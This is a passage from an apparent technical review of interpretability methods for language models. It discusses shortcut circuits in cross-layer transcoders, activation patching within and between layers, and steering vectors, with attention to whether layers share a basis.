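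Some of this agreement is built in. To change a cross-layer feature, Ameisen and colleagues fix the outputs of several MLPs at adjusted values. Adding each output vector as the model runs could count the effect twice, because a later MLP may already respond to the first addition. With the MLPs fixed and attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to have the predicted effect. The test is more informative about whether the change then spreads through further features as the graph predicts.

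### A skipped step

A small example shows how a cross-layer transcoder can reconstruct everything and still give the wrong circuit. Let p, q and r be perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for "Copenhagen", "Denmark" and "Danish". On a prompt that mentions Copenhagen, x is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The model has three MLPs:

1. The first reads x and writes x·p.
2. The second reads the amount of p in the stream and writes the same amount of q.
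3. The third reads the amount of q and writes the same amount of r.

The true circuit is p → q → r, and a transcoder for each layer would learn one feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature at the first layer, with activation x and output vectors p, q and r for the three MLPs. This transcoder reconstructs every MLP output exactly on every training prompt, but its graph has an edge straight from "Copenhagen" to "Danish", with no feature for "Denmark".

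The two accounts disagree once something interferes with the middle step:

| Situation | Amount of r in the model | Amount of r the single feature predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen in the prompt | 1 | 1 |
| No Copenhagen | 0 | 0 |
| Copenhagen, but q removed before the third MLP | 0 | 1 |
| No Copenhagen, but q added before the third MLP | 1 | 0 |

The output vectors p, q and r correctly describe what the three MLPs write, but it is a mistake to treat them all as direct effects of one feature. The third MLP writes r in response to the second MLP's output, so r is part of the total effect of "Copenhagen" but not its direct effect.

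Ameisen and colleagues report a possible real case. In the per-layer graph for the Zagreb prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph showed none of these interactions.

### Why training favours the shortcut

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective systematically causes such mistakes. In a Boolean toy model with a known circuit of several steps, the transcoder rewrites that circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

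The Copenhagen example shows why. If λ and c are 1 and every output vector has length 1, the sparsity penalty for three separate features is 3 · tanh(1), or 2.28. The single feature's joined output vector has length √3, so its penalty is tanh(√3), or 0.94. Both options reconstruct the MLP outputs perfectly, so training favors the single feature.

Adding up the lengths of the output vectors, as the crosscoder loss does, would make the penalties for the two solutions equal only without the tanh. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the single feature's penalty would be only tanh(3), or 0.995, while the three separate features would have a total penalty of 2.28. Limiting the number of active features directly has the same problem, because a feature counts once however many output vectors it has.

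The shortcut works only if "Denmark" always comes from "Copenhagen" in the training text. Real text also mentions Aarhus, Danish kings and Denmark itself, and under the shortcut each would need a separate early feature with an output vector for "Danish". A single "Denmark" feature at the third layer might use less of the transcoder's limited capacity than all of these. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text reduces the risk.

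Shortcuts also need many more features when a computation combines many intermediate results. Suppose an output depends on whether ten pairs of binary inputs all differ. Computing this step by step takes 20 features to compare the pairs and one to combine the results. A lookup table for the whole computation needs 1,024 features, one for each combination in which every pair differs. But only one of these is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty still favours the table if the transcoder has enough features for it.

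Another defence is that the transcoder has to match every MLP's output, not just the model's final answer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to making two sorting algorithms agree on the contents of memory after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. This is a fair point about per-layer transcoders, which predict each MLP's output from that layer's own input, but it is much weaker for cross-layer ones. In the Copenhagen example, the single feature matches every step but doesn't compute each step from the one before.

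Per-layer transcoders aren't always faithful either. Olah trained one to imitate a layer that computes absolute values, using data that repeated one particular input. The transcoder learned a feature that detected that input and produced its answer, although the layer had no such mechanism. In the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the two kinds of transcoder also matched the direction of the original model's response about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error after one layer, but the largest ones accumulated error slightly faster over several layers.

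So the per-layer graph may be wrong when the two disagree. The model may have memorized an answer that the per-layer transcoders attribute to several general features. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that shorter paths are easier to trace, because one missing feature in a long chain makes it impossible to trace any further back.

### Detecting and correcting shortcuts

Olah proposes adding a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Computing the full matrices would take too much computation, so the method compares their effects on random vectors. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the memorized feature, though it slightly rotated some of the other features.

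The same idea should work against skipped steps. In the Copenhagen example, the third MLP's output depends on the amount of q in its input, so its Jacobian is r·qᵀ. The shortcut's prediction for that MLP doesn't depend on the MLP's input, so the corresponding Jacobian is zero and the penalty would be large. Olah tested the penalty only on the toy problem and warns against matching the Jacobian perfectly, because part of it reflects unrelated features that happen to use the same MLP units.

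Counting the active features at each layer is an easier way to check for possible shortcuts. If shortcuts are common, early layers should have unusually many active features and late layers few. Uneven counts alone don't prove that there are shortcuts, however. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) notes that a penalty summed over layers lets training use more features wherever reconstruction is harder, usually in the middle of the network. Since the first layers are typically easier to reconstruct, an excess there is stronger evidence of shortcuts than an excess in the middle.

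The most direct check is to interrupt the suspected path in the original model. If a cross-layer feature appears to act directly on a late MLP, researchers can remove the candidate intermediate direction just before that MLP and see whether the MLP's output changes. In the example, removing q eliminates r, which shows that the cross-layer feature left out a step. If the concept only persists through the layers in between, removing a direction other than the concept's own should have little effect.

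Removing cross-layer features one at a time is less informative. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature usually had no measurable effect on the output. On average, only 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect. Other features apparently compensate for the loss, so a feature can be part of the real circuit even if removing it changes nothing measurable. Ameisen and colleagues change a group of related features together, which gives a clearer result but can confirm only what the group does as a whole.

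## Patching activations within a layer and between layers

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run and measures how the output changes. The standard version patches the activation into the same layer it came from, so it doesn't need the layers to share a basis. Newer methods move an activation to a different layer, often with no correction, so they test the shared-basis assumption directly.

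### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find which activations in GPT-2 XL matter when the model recalls a fact. They called the method causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", it works like this:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation (the clean run).
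2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and the model usually loses the answer (the corrupted run).
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved clean one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Do this for every layer and position.

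Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of ratio directly, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 100 (full recovery).

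Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They then restored activations while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Information from the clean subject evidently has to pass through the middle MLPs. This finding later guided the choice of which layers' weights to edit.

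### What same-layer patching needs

Patching a clean activation from layer 15 back into layer 15 doesn't require layers to share a basis, because the same later layers process it as in the clean run. The map from a layer to itself is exactly the identity. Rotating the coordinates at that layer, and converting back before the next one, would change the saved activation and the one it replaces in the same way, leaving the result unchanged. Drift in the basis across later layers doesn't matter either, because the model's own forward pass computes the patch's effect on them.

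The method needs a sensible comparison run, because a patch can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model processes the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence finds where it stores the language.

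Corrupting a prompt with noise is riskier than using a second prompt for comparison. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP tracing but swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. In another task, noise made a first-layer attention head that detects repeated names look harmful, though earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, which breaks its normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping tokens instead.

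The later layers also receive a state that combines an activation from one run with surrounding activations from another, a combination that may never occur in ordinary text. Using prompts that line up token by token and differ in one word keeps the mismatch small.

A patch that doesn't change the output is hard to interpret, even within one layer. If the model gives the answer only when components A and B are both clean, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, although A is essential. According to *PatchLens* (2026), an unchanged output means that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which would be wrong in this case. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run would reveal both components. But if either component is enough on its own, corrupting one does nothing, while restoring one works. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real models have backup heads, which make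 up for part of the loss when another head fails.

### Comparing one layer with another

Most patching results appear as a curve of effect against layer, and people easily fall back on the shared-basis assumption when they interpret it. Suppose that patching the residual stream works equally well at every layer from 5 to 15. Each patch used its own layer's activation, so the curve would look the same whether the model kept the same vector throughout or the concept's direction turned 90 degrees along the way. Distinguishing these cases would require inserting the activation from layer 5 at layer 15.

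The curve doesn't show how much each layer contributes either. An activation from layer 20 contains the results of all the layers before it, so restoring it can repair the answer even if layer 20 added nothing. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) patched the stream from one question into another in Pythia-2.8b. The patch had no effect before layer 13, and after layer 27 it mostly replaced the output with the first question's answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) likewise found that patching the stream showed roughly when information arrived, but not which attention blocks brought it in.

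A curve can also fall while the information is still present. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it a list of countries and capitals that ended with "Russia", then replaced the activation at "Russia" with the one from a matching prompt about Japan. The answer changed to "Tokyo" when they patched layer 21 or earlier, but stayed "Moscow" from layer 22 on, because information about the country had already reached later tokens.

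### Patching a subspace

Replacing a whole activation brings in everything that differs between the two runs. To transfer a single concept, researchers can patch only a few directions:

h′ = h(target) + P·(h(source) − h(target))

Here P projects onto the chosen directions. The patch needs no shared basis if those directions come from the layer being patched. If they come from another layer, drift weakens the patch twice, once in measuring the difference and once in writing it back. With a cosine of c between the other layer's direction and the current layer's, only c² of the intended change arrives along the current layer's direction. A cosine of 0.59 leaves 35%, and the patch also adds an unintended component perpendicular to that direction.

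Zahedi and colleagues tested a closely related edit, which replaces one country with another so that the model gives the new country's capital. At layer 20, using the unembedding directions unchanged worked for 2% of pairs. Carrying those directions back to layer 20 with the average Jacobian raised this to 73%. Random edits of the same size as the successful ones almost never worked. Part of the gap may be due to edit size, since each edit moves the activation by an amount that depends on how much of the old country's direction the activation contains. Still, the identity map from the output to layer 20 clearly fails here, and a causal map largely corrects the failure.

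### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching isolates the effect of one component, the sender, on a later one, the receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to":

1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, and save the activations from both.
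2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the altered run. Hold all other attention heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLPs and normalization. Save the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved one, and measure the output.

The sender's output reaches the receiver along the residual path, where the identity map is correct. It can also change the outputs of the MLPs in between, so a "direct" effect in this procedure includes those changes. The model computes them itself, so the procedure doesn't have to assume a map for them.

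Someone who takes a small direct effect to mean that two components aren't connected is making the shared-basis assumption again. Suppose a head at layer 5 writes a name, a head at layer 8 copies it into a different direction, and a head at layer 12 reads that direction. Path patching from layer 5 to layer 12 shows no effect because it freezes the head at layer 8. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls the residual stream a "common coordinate system" for attention heads and MLP units, which is true only in the sense that their outputs are added in the same space.

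### Inserting an activation into another prompt

Patching can also decode an activation by inserting it into a prompt that gets the model to describe it. In *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), the user chooses the target prompt, position, model and layer, and a map f to apply to the activation before inserting it. When the target is the output layer, using the identity as f gives the logit lens, and using an affine map gives the tuned lens.

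Some Patchscopes use the same source and target layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one to decode the model's next-token prediction. They patched an activation into the last position of a prompt that repeats random tokens, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; ?", at the layer it came from. In all four models, from layer 10 upwards, this recovered the model's own top prediction more often than the logit lens or a regression map did. The result shows that a model can still interpret an activation outside its original text, but not whether it can do so at a different layer.

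A second experiment patched activations between layers. The activation of a subject, such as "United States", was taken from ordinary text and inserted into a prompt like "The largest city in x", using every pair of source and target layers in GPT-J. Patching was significantly more accurate than a trained linear probe on six of 12 tasks. For naming a country's currency, it scored 51%, compared with 18% for the probe. However, patching was scored as correct if any target layer produced the right answer, while the probe had one attempt per example.

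Among individual layer pairs, success was highest when both layers were in the early to middle part of the network, so activations there are at least partly interchangeable. Activations from late layers did worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards predicting the next token, and suggest that a more flexible f might recover the information. Late target layers also did worse, for a reason unrelated to the basis. The placeholder "x" stays in the early layers, where later tokens can still attend to it. When the researchers inserted the activation for "Paris Hilton" at layer 7, the model wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

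In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) rely on the assumption more openly. They hypothesize that residual connections lead to "a unified representation across different layers". They insert activations from any layer at layer 3 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using a prompt that asks the model to summarize the message at that position. In a test on text-based games, the model had to choose between two states of an object, such as open or closed. It was right 60–80% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so results near 60% are weak evidence.

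Accuracy rose with the source layer, even though later layers are further from the target, layer 3. Drift therefore can't be the only thing affecting accuracy. Later activations probably contain more information about the object's state, which may outweigh any loss from the change of coordinates.

The model that describes an activation can also add information of its own. Chen and colleagues score each word by how much more likely it is with the activation inserted than without it. If "Mount Everest" scores highly but "is a popular tourist attraction" doesn't, the second part is probably just a plausible continuation. This control wouldn't catch facts that the model infers from the activation. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) decoded "The capital of France is" in Phi-2, a 32-layer model. A Patchscope produced "Paris" from layer 6, and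 the logit lens only from around layer 24. The Patchscope may have decoded information that the logit lens missed, or its remaining layers may have computed "Paris" from "France".

Ma and Wolfinger's own method avoids moving the activation to a different layer. It runs the activation through the rest of the model from its original layer, and lets each later attention block see only that position. This needs no fitted map, but cutting off the context gives the later layers an unusual state.

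### Back-patching

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) moved activations back to earlier layers to repair wrong answers. They studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first identify John Lennon, then recall Yoko Ono. Using a Patchscope, they found that the first step usually finishes in early layers, at the word "Imagine", and that the second answer appears in later layers, at the end of the prompt. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not store the fact that the second step needs.

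Back-patching saves an activation from a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and inserts the activation at an earlier layer in the same token position. This gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. Across six Llama and Pythia models, back-patching corrected 32–66% of the two-step questions that each model got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. At the last token, it worked best when activations were moved from late layers to early ones.

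A case counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the answer by luck, 39% of cases would count as repaired. Luck probably explains less than this, because real attempts aren't independent and neighbouring pairs behave alike. But the right comparison is still a random vector tried at the same number of pairs. Under the same rule, back-patching "preserved" 100% of the answers that were already correct, because each question needed only one pair that left its answer correct. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as an analysis method, not a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows the right pair in advance.

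Ghandeharioun and colleagues repaired two-step answers in a similar way, by moving the result of the first step to where the second step needs it. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 50%, again counting a question as correct if the repair worked at any pair of layers. They tested only 46 questions, and the method relied on knowing where each step began.

If patching in random vectors doesn't produce the same repairs, then early layers can use at least part of a late activation. This doesn't show that early and late layers share a basis, because a concept may still be strong enough for an early layer to detect when its late direction has a cosine of 0.5 with its early one. The repairs also don't establish why the model failed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that back-patching works by strengthening weak recall in early layers, not by giving a delayed first step more time. Both explanations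 require early layers to be able to use late activations.

A failed patch is harder to interpret. The activation may lack the information, or hold it in directions that the earlier layer doesn't read. It may also be too long, because a layer's write has less effect on a longer stream. A write of length 2 can turn a stream of length 10 by about 11 degrees, but a stream of length 50 by only about 2 degrees. An overlong activation can therefore pass through the early layers almost unchanged, even if they read it correctly.

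### Models trained to describe activations

Patchscopes and SelfIE use the model without fine-tuning it. LatentQA (2024) instead fine-tunes a copy of the model to answer questions about activations inserted into it. Activation oracles (2025) extend this to a wider range of training tasks and to activations from several depths, all inserted at the same early layer.

Training the describing model removes the need for a shared basis. If "France" has one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 30, the model can learn to recognize both. In effect it learns a separate, possibly nonlinear map for each source layer, so its success isn't evidence that directions stay the same across layers. A better test of drift would be to train the model on activations from layers 10 and 30, then test it on layer 20. If it did much worse than a model trained on layer 20, that would suggest it had learned separate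 maps.

Like the tuned lens, these models can learn to infer an answer that the original model hasn't computed, so they need the same control, a version trained on the embeddings alone. Even a correct description doesn't show that the original model uses the information. Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" and at the last token. For US questions of this kind, swapping in another state at the city's name made the model answer with that state's capital in 92% of pairs, but doing so at the last token worked in at most 8%.

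### A control procedure for patches between layers

Four patches help to separate the possible reasons for success and failure. To test a transfer from layer l to layer m, insert each of these at layer m:

1. **Raw:** the activation from layer l, unchanged.
2. **Norm-matched:** the same activation, rescaled to the typical length at layer m.
3. **Mapped:** the activation passed through a map fitted between the two layers on other text, then rescaled in the same way.
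4. **Random:** a random vector of the same length as the patch it is compared with. This takes two versions if the raw and rescaled lengths differ.

An activation from an unrelated prompt is a useful control alongside the random vector, because it has the statistics of real activations. A same-layer patch from a run where layer m is known to hold the information gives an upper bound on the expected effect. If this patch also fails, the target prompt or layer is unsuitable, and the other results provide little evidence about the basis.

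The choice of map matters most for back-patching. A regression from layer 30 to layer 10 is trained to predict the layer 10 activation for the same token. If information identifying John Lennon first appears at layer 20, the regression will tend to remove it, even though the patch was meant to deliver it. A regression from an earlier layer to a later one can add content that usually appears later. A Procrustes rotation is safer in both directions because it rotates the activation without removing anything.

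| Raw | Norm-matched | Mapped | Random | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Fails | The layers are compatible enough for this use |
| Fails | Works | Works | Fails | The activation had the wrong length |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | The directions had drifted, or the map supplied the answer |
| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | The map is poor or removes the relevant content |
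| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is missing, or the map can't translate it |
| Works | Works | Works | Works | The prompt or the disturbance itself produces the answer |

When only the mapped patch works, one can pass an activation that lacks the information through the same map. If the answer still appears, the map or the prompt supplied it. When every patch fails, one can patch the activation at its own layer, in a prompt where it should change the answer. If this works, the activation contains the information and the problem is in moving it between layers.

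The results will be success rates, so the size of each difference matters. Researchers should choose the pair of layers on one set of prompts and report results on another. Zahedi and colleagues chose their layer this way, repeatedly splitting their examples in half, and their success rates changed by at most five percentage points. If the claim is that some pair of layers works for each prompt, researchers should give the random vectors the same number of attempts.

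## Steering with a vector at one layer or at many

Unlike activation patching, steering usually adds the same vector on every prompt to push the model towards a behaviour such as refusing requests or taking risks. The vector comes from a particular layer, so adding it at a different layer requires a map between the two.

### Building a steering vector

The standard recipe subtracts one average activation from another. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) applied it to a whole dataset of contrasting pairs, where an earlier method had used a single pair of prompts. In the version that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* follows, the steps are:

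1. Collect multiple-choice questions where one answer shows the target behaviour and the other doesn't.
2. Append the matching answer to each question to make a positive sample, and the other answer to make a negative one.
3. Run all the samples through the model and record the activations at layer l.
4. Compute v(l) = (mean of the positive samples) − (mean of the negative samples).
5. During generation, add α·v(l) to the residual stream at layer l.

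The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. The 2023 method adds the vector at every position after the prompt.

These differences can have very different lengths. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the raw lengths varied more than 100-fold across layers. The study therefore rescaled each vector to length one, written v̂(l), and multiplied it by σ(l), the standard deviation of ordinary activations along that direction:

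h(l) ← h(l) + α·σ(l)·v̂(l)

With this scaling, α = 1 is a shift of one standard deviation at any layer. Without it, a vector may fail at a new layer only because its length is wrong there.

### Four ways to use the vector

| Use | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One vector at its own layer | v(12) at layer 12 | Later layers respond to this direction |
| One vector at several layers | v(12) at layers 12 to 20 | The direction has the same meaning and effect at all nine layers |
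| A separate vector for each layer | v(12) at layer 12, v(13) at layer 13, and so on | The combined dose is about right |
| One average vector | The mean of v(12) to v(20), at any of those layers | The nine directions are similar enough to average |

Using a vector at its own layer requires no map between layers. Using a separate vector for each layer also avoids the identity map, but it can count the same change twice. In an unsteered model, v(14) already includes the effect that the concept's content at layer 12 has on layer 14. Adding both v(12) and v(14) therefore applies part of the shift twice, once through the network and once directly.

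When a vector is added at many layers, it is easy to mistake a larger total dose for a better choice of layers. The risk-taking study steered at every other layer within a range, for example from layer 8 to layer 22 in Llama 3.1 8B. Cutting the number of steered layers by about a quarter left 85% of the effect, and cutting it by about half left 61%. The effect fell slightly less than the number of layers did, which suggests that the total dose mattered more than any particular layer.

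### How long a steering direction lasts

The study's directions have a cosine of about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away, and near chance with those eight layers away. If these cosines are positive and halve every two layers, a vector averaged over eight alternate layers would have a cosine of about 0.63 with each layer's own direction in the middle of the range and 0.45 at the ends. A direction reused from the middle would have a cosine of about 0.06 with the one at the far end. Averaging is therefore a safer compromise than reuse, but separate vectors fit each layer much better.

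Averaging over layers causes more trouble when researchers compare two concepts. In the risk-taking study, averaging each concept's direction over the layers before taking the cosine, instead of averaging the cosines from each layer, changed the results by a factor of about eight.

This happens because averaging across layers shrinks the components that turn with depth and preserves the rest. Suppose two directions share a component of length 0.8 that turns, and each has its own fixed component of length 0.6. Their cosine within any layer is 0.64. If the shared component is perpendicular to its earlier versions at each of eight layers, averaging divides its length by √8, and the cosine between the two averages falls to 0.18. If the directions instead share the fixed component and each has its own turning one, the cosine rises from 0.36 to 0.82. Averaging leaves the cosine unchanged only if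 every part of both directions turns in the same way.

The exception was the direction for risk-taking personas, which lasted much longer. The study built it from activations averaged over the model's own responses, whereas most of the others came from the last token of a prompt. That may be why it lasted longer, but the study didn't test this.

Lasting longer did not make the persona direction better at changing behaviour. In two games where the models chose how much risk to take, neither the persona direction nor any other direction built from personality descriptions affected their choices clearly more than random directions did. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games drifted like the rest but had by far the largest effects, with a median effect 42 times the standard deviation for random directions. Each acted at its own layer, so it didn't need to match the directions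 at later layers.

Other steering vectors seem to drift less across layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors built with different prompt cues, each taken from the layer selected for it. In Gemma-3 12B, three vectors came from layers between 12 and 41, yet their pairwise cosines were 0.49 to 0.82. The vectors that aligned with none of the others all came from very early layers (1 to 7). The high cosines could partly reflect a few coordinates that are large in every such difference. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the vectors at the same layers would test this.

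Two steering vectors can have similar effects even when the cosine between them is low. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared manual steering vectors for an author's style with vectors predicted by a trained network. At the same layers the two were almost perpendicular, with average cosines of −0.03 to −0.05, but they reached similar accuracy in imitating the style. The manual vectors were concentrated in a few coordinates, while the predicted ones were spread over many.

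A vector can also work at a layer other than the one it came from. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a sparse-autoencoder feature from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added its output vector at earlier layers. The effect was comparably strong, even though the most similar features at other layers had lower cosine similarity to it, and weaker effects, the further they were from layer 28.

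Success in moving a steering vector to an earlier layer is only weak evidence of a shared basis, because the vector still reaches its original layer. A vector moved from layer 28 to layer 24, for example, reaches layer 28 along the residual path, together with whatever the layers in between add in response. A vector moved to a later layer does not pass through its original layer, and the layers that would have acted on it have already run.

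### An early vector need not become the later one

If steering works at both layer 5 and layer 20, the layers in between might be transforming the early vector into the later one. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* by training vectors with reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. They trained each vector separately, for a single layer, and left all the other weights unchanged.

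Steering with a vector at a single layer worked for most layers. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six benchmarks under the usual sampling. A vector at the first layer raised this to 35.1%, and one at layer 14 raised it to 40.0%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 43.8%.

To follow an early vector, they ran the model with and without it and subtracted the activations at each later layer:

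shift at layer l = (activation with the vector at layer i) − (activation without it)

They then compared the shift at each token with the average shift over all tokens. The cosine between them was at least 0.8 one layer after the insertion, declined with distance but stayed above 0.3, and rose again in later layers. So the vector kept producing a fairly consistent shift across tokens, though the direction of the shift changed. They also compared the shift with the steering vector trained for layer l, and this cosine quickly fell to nearly zero.

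The early vector therefore improves the answer without turning into the later one. For example, it might strengthen a feature that a few middle layers use to choose the next step of a calculation. By layer 20, the stream would contain the results of that choice. The layer 20 vector has to improve the answer in another way, because those middle layers have already run.

Two perpendicular vectors at the same layer could still have the same effect, as the style vectors did. To check this, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither performed as well as the original, which supports their view that steering at different depths uses different mechanisms. But they tested only two layers, and a vector that performs less well could still use the same mechanism weakly.

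The effects did converge by the end of the network, where the average shifts from all layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The vectors may end up promoting the same behaviour, but the network itself could also cause the convergence. Fernando and Guitchounts found that different vectors inserted into Llama move towards a few directions, so random vectors of the same length might converge too and would be a useful control.

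The last layer's vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. It mainly raised the probability that the output would open with the word "To". Adding "To" to the unsteered model's prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement that the vector gave.

Sinii and colleagues also found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5% and 38.2%. They traced the low scores to the normalization at the input of layer 25. Drift couldn't have made the vectors point in the wrong direction, because each was trained for the layer where it was used.

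### Choosing a layer with the logit lens

People often steer at a middle layer by default. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes using the logit lens to choose the layer. Billa measured how often the lens ranks the correct answer first at each layer, on a set of prompts with one-word answers. Billa then steered at every layer with that layer's own difference of means and recorded how much the probability of a target word rose.

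Across 24 concepts and five models, the lens's best accuracy for a concept predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, steering from London towards Paris had no effect at layer 13, where the lens's accuracy was zero. Steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

The evidence for choosing a layer within one concept is weaker. Lens accuracy and steering success both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other. After Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant. Some directions also came from only a few examples of the target word, three for analogies and four for word changes.

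Billa explains the result by the direct path, in which adding a vector that points towards the target word's output direction raises that word's score. This is a good approximation near the end of the network, but it leaves out how later layers respond to the vector. It therefore doesn't explain why steering at earlier layers fails, since later layers might have turned the vector into something useful, as they did for Sinii and colleagues.

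Drift can explain why the lens fails at early layers, since the lens assumes an identity map to the output, but it can't by itself explain why steering fails, because every vector was in its own layer's basis. A more likely reason is that an early difference of means doesn't capture the answer. Before the model has computed the answer "Spanish", prompts with that answer may differ from the others mainly in their wording. A trained linear classifier could separate them by wording, and Billa's classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, even where steering had no effect.

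That classifier also casts doubt on Billa's claim that the middle layers encode these concepts nonlinearly. A linear method could separate the prompts, so those layers may encode the concepts linearly, but along directions other than the output directions.

The raw logit lens was better than the tuned lens for picking a layer to steer. For four of the five main groups of prompts, it chose a layer with at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. The tuned lens did so only for geography, where the raw lens chose a layer with 0.1% of the best effect. The tuned lens's translator can produce an answer that the model hasn't written yet, so its accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to whether adding the answer there will help. The Jacobian lens would be a natural alternative, since it estimates how later layers respond to an added vector.

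The middle layer may still work for steering a broader behaviour. Billa found that steering towards refusal worked there in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The lens is most informative when the goal is to make the model produce one particular word.

### When the best layer depends on the prompt

The best layer to steer may vary from prompt to prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) studied 13 behaviours with 1,000 multiple-choice examples each. For each prompt, they steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer against strength. The slope measures how well steering works on that prompt.

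In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer, and using each prompt's best layer raised the slope by an average of 55%. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40 layers, the average distance was 6.5 layers and the average increase was 86%. These increases are upper limits, because finding a prompt's best layer requires trying every layer on that prompt.

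Gadgil and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the prompt which layer to steer. This raised the average slope by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. In Llama, the share of prompts that steering moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%.

Average drift can't explain these differences between prompts, since it is the same for all of them, and each vector was again used at its own layer. But later layers can respond differently to the vector depending on the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues prove this is possible by constructing a tiny model with four tokens and a ReLU between two layers. Two of the tokens need steering before the ReLU and the other two after it. The ReLU can cut off an added vector for one token and let it through for another, so nonlinearity alone is enough to produce such differences.

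Predicting a different vector for each prompt helped more than predicting the layer. With a fixed layer, it raised the slope by 67% in Llama and 26% in Qwen over the ordinary difference of means. Predicting both the vector and the layer worked best.

Gadgil and colleagues also steered at the two or three layers that their network ranked highest, using a separate vector for each. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with difference-of-means vectors, but one layer was better with vectors predicted for each prompt. On open-ended questions, two or three layers generally helped. They didn't report a comparison at equal total steering strength, so some of the gain may come from stronger steering.

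### Does steering carry over to other models?

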